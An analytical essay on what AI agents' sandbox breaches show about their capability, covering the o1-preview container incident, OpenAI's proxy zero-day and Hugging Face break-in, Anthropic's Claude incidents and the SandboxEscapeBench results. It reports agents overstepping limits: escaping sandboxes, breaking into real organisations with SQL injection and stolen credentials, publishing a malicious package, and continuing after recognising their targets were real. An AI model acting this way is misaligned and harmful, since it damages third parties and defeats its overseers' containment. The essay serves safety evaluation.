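# What an AI agent's sandbox breach shows about its capability, by how hard the breach was

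## Sandboxes, breaches and what a breach can show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results as it goes. Companies that build agents test them in closed computing environments called sandboxes, and in July 2026 two of those companies reported that agents had got out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under test had found and used a previously unknown flaw in the software that gave them their only permitted network access. The models had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, found in a search of 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic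 wrote that OpenAI's models "exploited a novel vulnerability to escape isolation", while its own had got out "via an open path".

Both companies had agents on the internet that should not have been there. The two cases differ greatly as evidence of what the agents can do, and explaining how much they differ requires some terminology and a little probability.

### Sandboxes, containers and proxies

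*Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a sandbox as a restricted environment that blocks potentially malicious software from all system resources except those it is authorised to use. When an agent is being tested, that software is whatever the model runs. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), classifies isolation by the tools a model may call, the protection of the host machine, and the systems the model can reach over a network. Each kind of isolation can fail separately, so an agent may have no way into the host but still have internet access.

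Most sandboxes for agents use containers. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that a container gives an application its own view of the operating system. The container holds only the application and its libraries, and relies on the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, for everything else. Sharing the kernel makes containers light and quick to start, but a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the real hardware. A container can run inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) built their container escape tests this way in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container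 Sandbox Escape*, and they cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that treats hypervisor isolation as the minimum.

A completely sealed machine is of little use for many tasks, because software work depends on packages, the ready-made libraries that programmers download from public registries. OpenAI therefore used a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from the registries, keeps copies and passes them to the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the proxy was meant to let agents install packages while reducing direct contact with the outside. But the proxy has to accept requests from the agents and send requests to the internet, so a flaw in it can give the agents a way to reach the internet.

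Testers run agents in sandboxes because nobody knows beforehand what a new model can do. UK AISI's main present concern is accidental damage to infrastructure. Cybersecurity tests are riskier because the agent's task is to attack something. In the usual format, capture the flag, the agent must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string (the flag). OpenAI and Anthropic both ran these tests without the filters that block misuse in their public products, to measure the most a model could do. Preventing harm therefore depended mostly on the sandbox.

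### Three grades of breach

Here, a breach is any crossing of a boundary the agent was meant to stay inside, whether or not it knew the boundary existed. The last clause matters for the Claude cases, because Anthropic's prompt had told the models they had no internet access. Breaches fall into three rough grades, based on what the agent had to find.

A *misconfiguration* is a setting that leaves a way through even though the software itself has no flaw, so the agent only has to notice it. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010) distinguishes badly chosen security settings from unintended errors in a program's design or code. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives containers that run with excessive privileges as a common example of misconfiguration.

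A *known vulnerability* is a software flaw that is already public. Most have a CVE number, an identifier from a catalogue that holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability (CVE Program, *About CVE*; terms defined in *Terminology*). An exploit is the working code or procedure that turns the flaw into access. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark devoted to turning vulnerabilities into exploits, stresses how much work this can take. An attacker may start with an error that corrupts a few bytes of memory and have to build up, stage by stage, to running their own code. Some known vulnerabilities have a finished public exploit, and others have only a description.

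An attacker may also need to exploit several weaknesses in a row. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a chain as a sequence of separate weaknesses in which one creates the conditions for the next. Incident reports use the word a little more loosely, for any series in which each weakness gives the attacker the access needed to exploit the next.

A *new vulnerability*, or zero-day, is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when the agent finds or uses it. Here the agent must discover the flaw as well as exploit it. Marchand and colleagues partly measured how much difficulty discovery adds by telling models which weakness a sandbox contained. On the harder tasks, the hint roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success. It did little for GPT-5 once it had a reasonable budget, so discovery is not equally hard for every agent.

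Some breaches are hard to grade, and most of the examples come from the OpenAI incident. Its agents used passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, which involved no software flaw and arguably no faulty setting. They also left one another messages on the proxy, using a shared login that OpenAI had issued to them for fetching packages. Scarfone and Mell would call this feature misuse, a separate category in which a feature works as designed but its designer trusted users too much. They concede that it may be hard to tell from their other two categories. For judging ability, both cases belong with misconfiguration, because the agents didn't have to find a flaw or write an exploit.

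Later in the same month, agents at OpenAI took a public exploit for a recently published kernel flaw and customised it until it worked on the machine they were on. The vulnerability was known, but the work was somewhere between copying an exploit and inventing one. Wang and colleagues note that small changes in kernel version or configuration can force an attacker to tailor the exploit to each build. A breach has to be graded by what was public when it happened, because new vulnerabilities later become known ones. One of the new flaws that OpenAI's agents found has since received a CVE number, so an agent that used it today would be using a known vulnerability.

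The most awkward case is a flaw that is new but easy to find. In one of the Claude incidents, the model got into a company's web application partly by SQL injection, which exploits a decades-old class of error in which an application passes a visitor's input to its database as if it were a command. The company presumably did not know of the flaw, so it was literally a new vulnerability. But anyone who had taken a beginner's security course would know to look for it, and Anthropic rightly describes the techniques as basic. Whether a flaw is new depends on who already knew of it. This correlates with how hard the flaw was to find, but that difficulty still has to be assessed separately.

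### When a breach is evidence of ability

A breach is evidence that an agent is highly capable only so far as a weaker agent would have been less likely to manage it. The standard way to put a number on this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(breach | strong agent) / P(breach | weak agent)

By Bayes' rule, an observer who learns of the breach should multiply the odds that the agent is strong by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

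In an invented example, a strong agent takes an open path out of its sandbox in 90% of runs and a weak agent does so in 80%, a ratio of about 1.1. If the only way out is instead a flaw nobody knows of, the strong agent finds it in 50% of runs and the weak one in 2%, a ratio of 25. An observer who began with a 20% belief that the agent was strong would move to 22% after seeing it take the open path, but to 86% after seeing it find the flaw. A breach by the unknown flaw is much better evidence of strength, even though the strong agent is less likely to get out that way, because the weak agent rarely does.

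Real models show something like this pattern. Marchand and colleagues found that small models often matched large ones on the most direct misconfigurations but did much worse when an escape required adapting an exploit or taking several careful steps in order. Each of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* gives the agent a real vulnerability to exploit. With standard defences switched off, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71 of the tasks that involved ordinary programs and its predecessor GPT-5.4 on 38, a ratio of 1.9. On the 193 tasks that involved the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and GPT-5.4 on one. That ratio of 22 is very uncertain because it rests on a single GPT-5.4 success, but the gap itself is hard to doubt, since Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 12 kernel tasks and no model besides it and GPT-5.5 succeeded on more than one. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the kernel's crowded shared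 memory, flaws that depend on timing the attacker cannot fully control, and very little feedback after a crash.

The agent did not have to find any of the flaws in that benchmark itself, so the grades above would count every success as a known vulnerability. Yet the ratio between the same two models ranges from about 2 to about 22. The grade of a breach is therefore only a first guess at the likelihood ratio, which can differ by a factor of ten from one flaw to another.

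The number of attempts matters too. Over 100 independent runs, the weak agent, with its invented 2% chance per run, has an 87% chance of at least one breach, and the strong agent is practically certain of one. The ratio for "a breach happened" therefore drops from 25 to about 1.15. Knowing the number of breaches helps, because one breach in 100 runs is about what we would expect from the weak agent and would be astonishing from the strong one. Headlines about escapes rarely include the number of attempts. In the OpenAI case even that number would be difficult to use, because the agents passed their discoveries to one another and the runs were not independent.

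### Why a breach sets only a floor

A breach shows the minimum ability an agent needed to do what it did. An easy breach does not show that the agent's ability is limited, because an agent trying to get the flag will normally take the easiest route it finds. A strong agent and a weak one could both get in with a weak password.

There is good evidence that agents behave this way. While building their benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped in four unintended ways, two of them through default login details that were still in place. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, including 90 through a flaw other than the one supplied. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, including 69 through a different flaw. Usually the agent had come across a nearby flaw that gave a more reliable exploit and switched to it. More rarely, it judged the supplied flaw unusable and looked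 for another. Wang and colleagues point out that the models may already have known some of these flaws from older versions of the software, so the 90 and the 69 are not counts of discoveries. None of the switches shows that the agent was unable to exploit the supplied flaw.

The same applies to the Claude incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities, but this describes only the route Claude took. One of the three models was Claude Mythos 5, whose predecessor, Mythos Preview, had written exploits for 157 of the *ExploitGym* tasks. The use of simple methods in one incident is not a reason to lower an estimate of such a model's capability.

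An easy breach can suggest that an agent's capability is limited only when the record shows that the agent first tried something harder and failed. Even then, the failure is evidence only about that attempt at that budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that failing to escape within a given amount of computation does not rule out an escape, and Mythos Preview was still producing additional exploits in *ExploitGym* well after the standard two-hour limit.

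### Capability and propensity

So far the argument has treated a breach as a matter of skill. Whether one happens depends also on whether the agent tries. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do. Roughly:

P(breach) = P(agent tries) × P(success | agent tries)

Agents can differ in breach rate because they differ in how often they try or in how often their attempts succeed. If two agents would each get through an open path in 90% of attempts, but one tries in every run and the other in one run out of ten, their breach rates are 90% and 9%. The likelihood ratio between them is 10, but it gives no information about skill because the agents differ only in how often they try.

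Benchmarks try to hold propensity fixed by telling the model what to do. Marchand and colleagues, for example, tell the model that it is in a container and must get out. Even so, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did in its own. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. A low score can therefore understate ability, which is another reason to treat observed successes as a lower bound.

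In accidental breaches, a model's propensity often explains more of what happened than its capability does. The three Claude models all used simple techniques, but they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, but whatever they show is about conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a clearer case at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. It had no network barrier to defeat, so the incident is not evidence that it could escape a sandbox.

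A breach through a new vulnerability tends to be evidence of both an agent's skill and its persistence. OpenAI reports that its models used substantial computation looking for a way onto the internet before they found the flaw in the proxy. Finding it took skill, and the models had to keep looking after the permitted routes had run out.

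## Breaches through an open path: o1 and Claude

A well-known early breach happened in 2024 and did no damage. OpenAI was running capture-the-flag tests on o1-preview, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering. The tested version lacked the additional safety training given to the public one. One task required the model to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container. According to the *o1 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published in September 2024, a bug in the test infrastructure kept that container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

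The model could not connect to the target container, suspected a network fault and searched the test network for it. It found the management interface of the host machine's container software, which a misconfiguration had left exposed to it. Anyone with access to this interface can list and start the containers on the host. The model identified the broken container, tried briefly to repair it, and then started a new copy altered to output the flag.

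This counts as a breach here because the model took control of part of a host it was not supposed to have any access to, though it went no further. OpenAI wrote that its infrastructure did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security and had remained secure. OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration it expects models to do, but also saw in it "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. When o1-preview could not reach its goal as intended, it acquired more access and used that.

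OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the final o1-preview solved 43% of high-school competition tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 7.3% of the professional ones, and OpenAI judged the version without the extra safety training to be about as good. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, and getting the flag through the host fit that pattern.

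### How commentators read the o1 case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, took the case as an early sign of danger in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...* (2024). He argued that o1 "went hard" because OpenAI's training had rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another way. In his view, the same habits led it to find a way around a broken target. He thought no equally simple model would have these habits on hard problems but lack them when a test breaks, though he allowed that further training might suppress the behaviour on familiar kinds of problem.

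Scott Alexander was less impressed by the hacking. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), he pointed out that the testers had told a hacking AI to hack into a file, had forgotten to put their own machines off limits, and had configured those machines so poorly that breaking in was very easy. He was still not entirely reassured, because an AI that hacked out of its test environment would have counted as clearly dangerous in 2010, and now that one had done roughly that, it was boring. He suspected that every feared behaviour will look boring once a real system does it, which makes it hard to draw a red line anywhere.

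Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because Alexander is mostly talking about how hard the route was and Yudkowsky about whether a model looks for one. Alexander is plainly right about the difficulty, but Yudkowsky's claim that persistence comes with problem-solving is harder to judge from one case. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that it had not seen the same behaviour from the full o1 model on its cybersecurity tasks, but a test suite with fewer broken tasks would also offer fewer occasions for it. Better evidence came from Anthropic two years later.

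### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found three incidents by the next day. They came from six of the 141,006 runs it examined, and each involved a different organisation. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

All six runs took place in environments from Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several AI companies. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection live. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques, including SQL injection and exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated services.

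Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate at which Claude uses an open path should be calculated only from runs in which the connection was live. Ideally, it would include only those in which the assigned task had also stalled, since most of the trouble began then.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was used in four of the six runs. The fictional company it was attacking shared its name with a real one. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target without getting the flag, then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company's website. Across the four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company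 must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 attacked through PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. A document in the fictional environment told new employees to install a package that did not exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026. The package was public for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude used to get into the company's database.

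The third model, an internal research prototype, lost its target when the target machine shut down on a 24-hour timer. It scanned roughly 9,000 alternatives and broke into one company's web application. Later it noticed that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. It concluded that the company was real and ended the attack.

### The September revision

In an alignment assessment of September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident that it had missed in its July search, bringing the total to seven runs and four models. In this incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried to quit the task, but a fault in the test software stopped the quit command from working, and it tried to quit seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it explored its surroundings and reached a third party's machine,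 where a password in a file gave it administrator access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. To test the explanation, its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and counted how often they continued.

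Opus 4.7's behavior depended on what it was told about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was real and years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly identified them as real about 1% of the time. Stronger hints made it more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, but it continued anyway. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the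 original route.

The most encouraging fact in the July report had been that the research prototype decided to stop. In replays from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been luck. But when the researchers gave it a working way to end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This counts against the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, because the prototype was about as capable as Mythos 5 and still stopped trying to get past the obstacle once it had a way to end the task.

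These findings are Anthropic's own. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. In October, METR staff published a critique, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report for August and does not replace that investigation.

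### Why the easy route understates Mythos 5

Attacks using weak passwords and a malicious package would be a poor guide to what Mythos 5 can do. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had done well in *ExploitGym* and had broken out of a sandbox when a tester asked it to. Mythos 5 did not need such skills in the PyPI incident; as Anthropic put it in August, the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

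To learn what an agent can do beyond an easy breach, someone has to close the easy routes and watch what it does next. The security firm Trail of Bits did this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which it had preview access. In the opening experiment of the firm's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the tester told the model to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. It escaped through recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After the tester installed every update, the model escaped again through flaws that were public but had not reached the people who package the software, or that nobody had classed as security problems. The tester then rebuilt the virtualisation software from its latest source code, and the model found several new vulnerabilities and escaped a third time.

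An observer who had seen only the first escape would have classed it under known vulnerabilities and concluded, correctly, that the model could use published flaws. But that conclusion would have seriously underestimated the model. In the Claude incidents the open connection stayed open, so, like the first escape, none of them shows what the model could have done if the easy path had been closed.

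OpenAI's models showed a similar mix of hard and easy breaches. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after disclosing the escape through a new vulnerability, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website from one of Irregular's environments. The circumstances were almost the same as in the Opus 4.7 case: a misconfigured connection, a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, and a basic security flaw. OpenAI stressed that the model had not used a zero-day. Anyone who judged the company's models by that incident alone would have greatly underestimated their capability.

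The closest thing to evidence of a capability limit in the Claude transcripts is Opus 4.7's failure on its assigned target. It spent 1,800 actions on that target, which was harder than the breach that followed. But the failure may not reflect the model's capability, because Anthropic reported that the model had difficulty reaching the simulated target at all, and a model cannot break into a machine it cannot reach. Anthropic has since asked its outside testers, among other things, to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

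### Persistence and improvisation

Some of these breaches took considerable work, even though the flaws were trivial. Mythos 5 settled on its package plan within its first 70 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. To publish, it needed a registry account, and for that an email address, but the email providers it tried required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It finally went back to email providers and found one that the registry accepted. Along the way, the transcript grew too long for the model's context window and the software condensed it, but the model kept to its plan.

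None of these steps is difficult for a person. The episode shows that the model could pursue one goal through more than a thousand actions and a series of failed subgoals, and could tell which earlier decision to revisit. In 2024 OpenAI described planning and backtracking as historical bottlenecks in applying AI to hacking, and it capped o1's attempts at 60 rounds of tool use. The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. For forecasting whether agents can carry out long operations, this persistence and backtracking matter more than the weakness of any password.

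The scan of roughly 9,000 targets is much weaker evidence of capability, because ordinary tools can scan that many addresses quickly and a single instruction can start them. The reasoning before the scan is more interesting. The research prototype spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. For instance, it sensibly checked whether security certificates matched the genuine ones, and they did. A good investigator would have designed similar tests and believed the results, but the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It reached the same wrong answer in 75% of replays.

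Persistence is also hard to interpret, because it can come from skill or from a failure to stop. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it is already on it. This may explain part of what looks like determination in these transcripts.

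The incidents are also extreme cases. Anthropic noted in August that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Searching those runs for break-ins picks out the few in which the model went furthest. The incidents can still support a claim about the model's minimum capability, since one long, coherent run shows that such runs are possible, but they give little evidence of how often Mythos 5 would manage another.

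The outcome also matters, because the package never reached its intended victim. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware. When the session ended, Claude was preparing another package. It had broken into a company it had not known existed but had not obtained the flag.

### Were the operators just careless?

A sceptic could blame the breaches on careless operators. Irregular and Anthropic left a connection open, told the models it was closed, and didn't say what was out of bounds. Models from two companies then got out through that connection. When such different models do the same thing, the most likely explanation is the environment they shared. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July, when it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

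This account of why the breaches happened is at least half right, and Anthropic still believes that none would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. The replays provide further support. Opus 4.7 attacked in about two-thirds of them, but in none once a sentence was added to the prompt, even though its skills were the same throughout. If the chance of a breach depends so heavily on the wording of a prompt, the breach is a poor measure of ability.

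But carelessness explains only why the path was there. The model still had to notice it, work out that it was useful, and use it without anyone suggesting the idea, and language models have not always been able to do that. OpenAI found o1-preview better than its predecessor GPT-4o at breaking an attack into parts and revising a failed plan, and attributed the rise in unintended solutions partly to this improvement in reasoning. Even o1-preview was near the limit of its ability. When METR tested it at about the same time with only basic software for acting in steps, it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from its environment. An operator who left a management interface open to a model from 2022 would have been just as careless, but the model would have been far less likely to exploit it.

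The reply is sound, but it supports less than it may seem to. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o was general, and OpenAI did not report how often either model would have got the flag from that broken task. The reply has also weakened over time. In 2024, an unprompted breach through an open path was decent evidence that a model belonged to a new and more capable generation. By 2026, so many models could manage one that it hardly distinguished between them, and the likelihood ratio had moved towards 1. Marchand and colleagues found that small models kept up with large ones on the most direct container misconfigurations.

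An attempted breach may even have become a sign of lower capability. In its September assessment, Anthropic gave eight models simulated tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, and Mythos 5 tried in 59%. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried. These were attempts in a simulation, and Anthropic cautions against reading much into the exact order of the models.

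## SandboxEscapeBench: escapes at five levels of difficulty

SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026 by Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and UK AISI, is the most careful attempt so far to set the difficulty of a sandbox escape in advance, which nobody had done in the o1 and Claude incidents. The team built 18 containers with weaknesses of graded difficulty, told models to escape, and counted how often they succeeded. Every model gets the same instructions and surroundings, so differences in success are easier to interpret than differences between incidents.

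Few other projects do anything similar. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks, but that category is broad and includes a test of whether an agent will run or write code already known to be risky. *AgentEscapeBench* tests escapes from a wider range of sandboxes, including browsers and minimal virtual machines, but it compares models by sandbox technology rather than by how long a person would need to get out.

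### Eighteen weak containers

Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise. The model works at a command line inside a container, and the flag is in a file on the virtual machine that hosts the container, so the model must escape the container to read it. A model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses. The software accepts only the exact flag, so a partial escape scores nothing.

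In most tasks the model has administrator rights within the container. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. The prompt gives it the role of a researcher for an ethical hacking firm and permits anything needed to complete the challenge, but doesn't name the weakness. Nobody is watching for intruders, so the model doesn't need to be stealthy. This is one reason Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as the chance of breaking into a defended system.

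Four of the tasks concern orchestration software (here Kubernetes), which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their privileges, and six concern the kernel. Eight of the 18 weaknesses are misconfigurations, mostly containers with privileges they should not have. The other ten are vulnerabilities that became public between 2016 and 2024, so no task requires finding a new one.

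Marchand and colleagues chose weaknesses with a reproducible public exploit and wrote a reference solution for each task. They gave the solutions to models to confirm that every flag could be obtained. In the first round, nine models attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. Of the 810 planned runs, 760 produced results.

Even with these precautions, models found four routes to the flag that the designers had not intended. Two relied on default login details. In the other two, a model ignored the kernel flaw that the task was about and used an easier one, also long public, in the same outdated kernel. The team closed all four routes and checked transcripts for more. UK AISI took this as an example of how easily container setups end up with gaps, even when security-conscious people design them. Such gaps also limit what any difficulty rating can show, because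 the rating describes the weakness the designers had in mind and an agent may escape through an easier one.

### Difficulty in expert time

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on an estimate of how long a professional would need to solve it. The imagined professional is familiar with container escapes, knows that escape is the goal, can look things up online and takes a fairly direct route. Marchand and colleagues don't report timing anyone on the tasks.

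Level 1 tasks are obvious misconfigurations that should take under 10 minutes, and level 2 tasks need well-known techniques and 10 to 30 minutes. The time estimates overlap at the higher levels, with about half an hour to two hours for level 3, half an hour to about an hour for level 4, and one to two hours for level 5. Three of the seven level 3 tasks have the same estimate as the level 5 tasks, which is longer than the estimate for either level 4 task. The expert was evidently rating the kind of work as well as the time. Level 3 calls for specific knowledge of a vulnerability or a process with several steps, level 4 for research into a complex flaw, and level 5 for a deep understanding of the system.

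Two more experts later rated the tasks without seeing the first expert's scores. Marchand and colleagues measured agreement among the three with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no better than if their scores had been shuffled at random among the tasks. The version used here is for ordered scales, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts far more than one between 4 and 5. The three experts reached 0.816, which means their disagreement was about 18% of what chance would predict. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they rely on ratings.

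Most of this agreement is about which tasks are easy. All three experts gave the same score to five of the six tasks that the first expert placed at levels 1 and 2, but to only two of the other 12. The published tables of disagreements are enough to recover every individual rating, and alpha for those 12 tasks alone is only about 0.40. Some drop is inevitable because alpha falls when the tasks are more alike, but several of the disagreements are large. One level-5 task received a 5, a 4 and a 3, and one level-3 task received a 3, a 4 and a 5. Experts can reliably tell a ten-minute misconfiguration from a kernel exploit, but they are much less reliable at ranking exploits against each other. By early 2026, the strongest models had already mastered everything below that part of the scale.

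### The first results

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in about 40% of runs at level 3. No model escaped at level 4 or 5 in the results Marchand and colleagues first published. Smaller models started failing at easier levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 67% of runs at level 1, 40% at level 2 and none at level 3.

The two leading models' 40% success rate at level 3 came from three tasks, which each model solved in at least four runs out of five. Neither model ever solved the other four. Estimates of how long a professional would need did not separate the solved tasks from the unsolved ones. Two of the three solved tasks had estimates of one to two hours, while one of the unsolved tasks had an estimate of about half an hour.

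The type of weakness separated solved from unsolved tasks much better than expert time did. Two of the three solved tasks were misconfigurations, and all four unsolved ones were known vulnerabilities. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5 solved all eight misconfigurations and only one of the ten known vulnerabilities. In March 2026, then, knowing whether an escape had used a misconfiguration or a known vulnerability would have been more informative than knowing how many minutes an expert would have needed.

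In one successful run, Opus 4.5 escaped from a container with one privilege too many, a hard misconfiguration that should have taken a professional one to two hours to exploit. The model used 47 tool calls. It ruled out some more obvious ways of reaching the host, worked out which privileges it had, and recognised that one of them allowed an escape technique from 2014. Its first attempt at the technique failed, and it corrected the mistake. The escape required debugging and recalling a known technique, but not inventing a new one.

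With only five runs per task, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. The paper's 95% confidence interval for five failures in five runs includes success rates of up to 43%. A model with a 13% chance of success per run would fail all five about half the time.

The zeros have already needed a correction. Marchand and colleagues first reported an overall success rate of 49% for Opus 4.5. Their revised results raise it to 52% and credit the model with two successes in five runs on a level-5 task, so a level-5 task had been solved before any of the newer models were tested. The paper also gives a figure of 56%, which matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 out of 18).

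### The update

Marchand and colleagues presented their work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The revised paper includes results for newer models, which had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once. GPT-5.5 solved 15, and GPT-5.4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 each.

For five of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which each one escaped. The first three models had 2.5 million tokens per run, and the last two had 100 million.

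| Level | Tasks | Estimated expert time | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 min | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 min | 40% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 min–2 h | 0% | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 min–1 h | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 h | 0% | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 18% | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

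Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had crashed. Crashes also accounted for between 47% and 65% of the other three models' failures. Some crashes took down the whole virtual machine, typically after a kernel exploit, but most broke only the container or the software around it. Crashes tended to come early. In Mythos Preview's median failure, the sandbox stopped responding 16% of the way through the run, and the model could do nothing useful after that.

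How to count these runs depends on the question. They are weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview could have found and exploited the weakness, because the environment crashed before the model ran out of approaches or budget. If the question is whether an agent would escape a real system in one attempt, a crash should count as a failure, because it would end the attack and probably alert the operator. Trail of Bits had the same problem with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which froze the host machine about an hour into the firm's experiment. The tester's main job was to reboot the machine by hand, which a real victim is unlikely to do for an attacker.

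Crashes may also explain why Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4. Seven of its 14 crashes came in the ten runs at level 4. Both level-4 tasks run on Kubernetes, which has many parts that an agent can break. The low score may therefore be due more to a fragile environment than to a weakness that is hard to exploit. However, the three other recent models never solved a level-4 task, and many of their failures elsewhere involved no crash.

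### Compute

The update changed the models and the budget together, so the rise in scores can't all be due to better models. In the first round, Marchand and colleagues had already measured how much the budget matters. They noted when each successful run reached the flag and calculated what the success rate would have been if they had stopped every run earlier. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens:

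success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

On this pattern, going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 adds about as many percentage points to the success rate as going from 100,000 to a million. This can't continue indefinitely, since the rate can't exceed 100%. Marchand and colleagues stress that the pattern holds for the benchmark as a whole and not necessarily for any single weakness. If each task became solvable at its own token threshold, and the thresholds were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the overall success rate would rise steadily even though each task went abruptly from impossible to easy.

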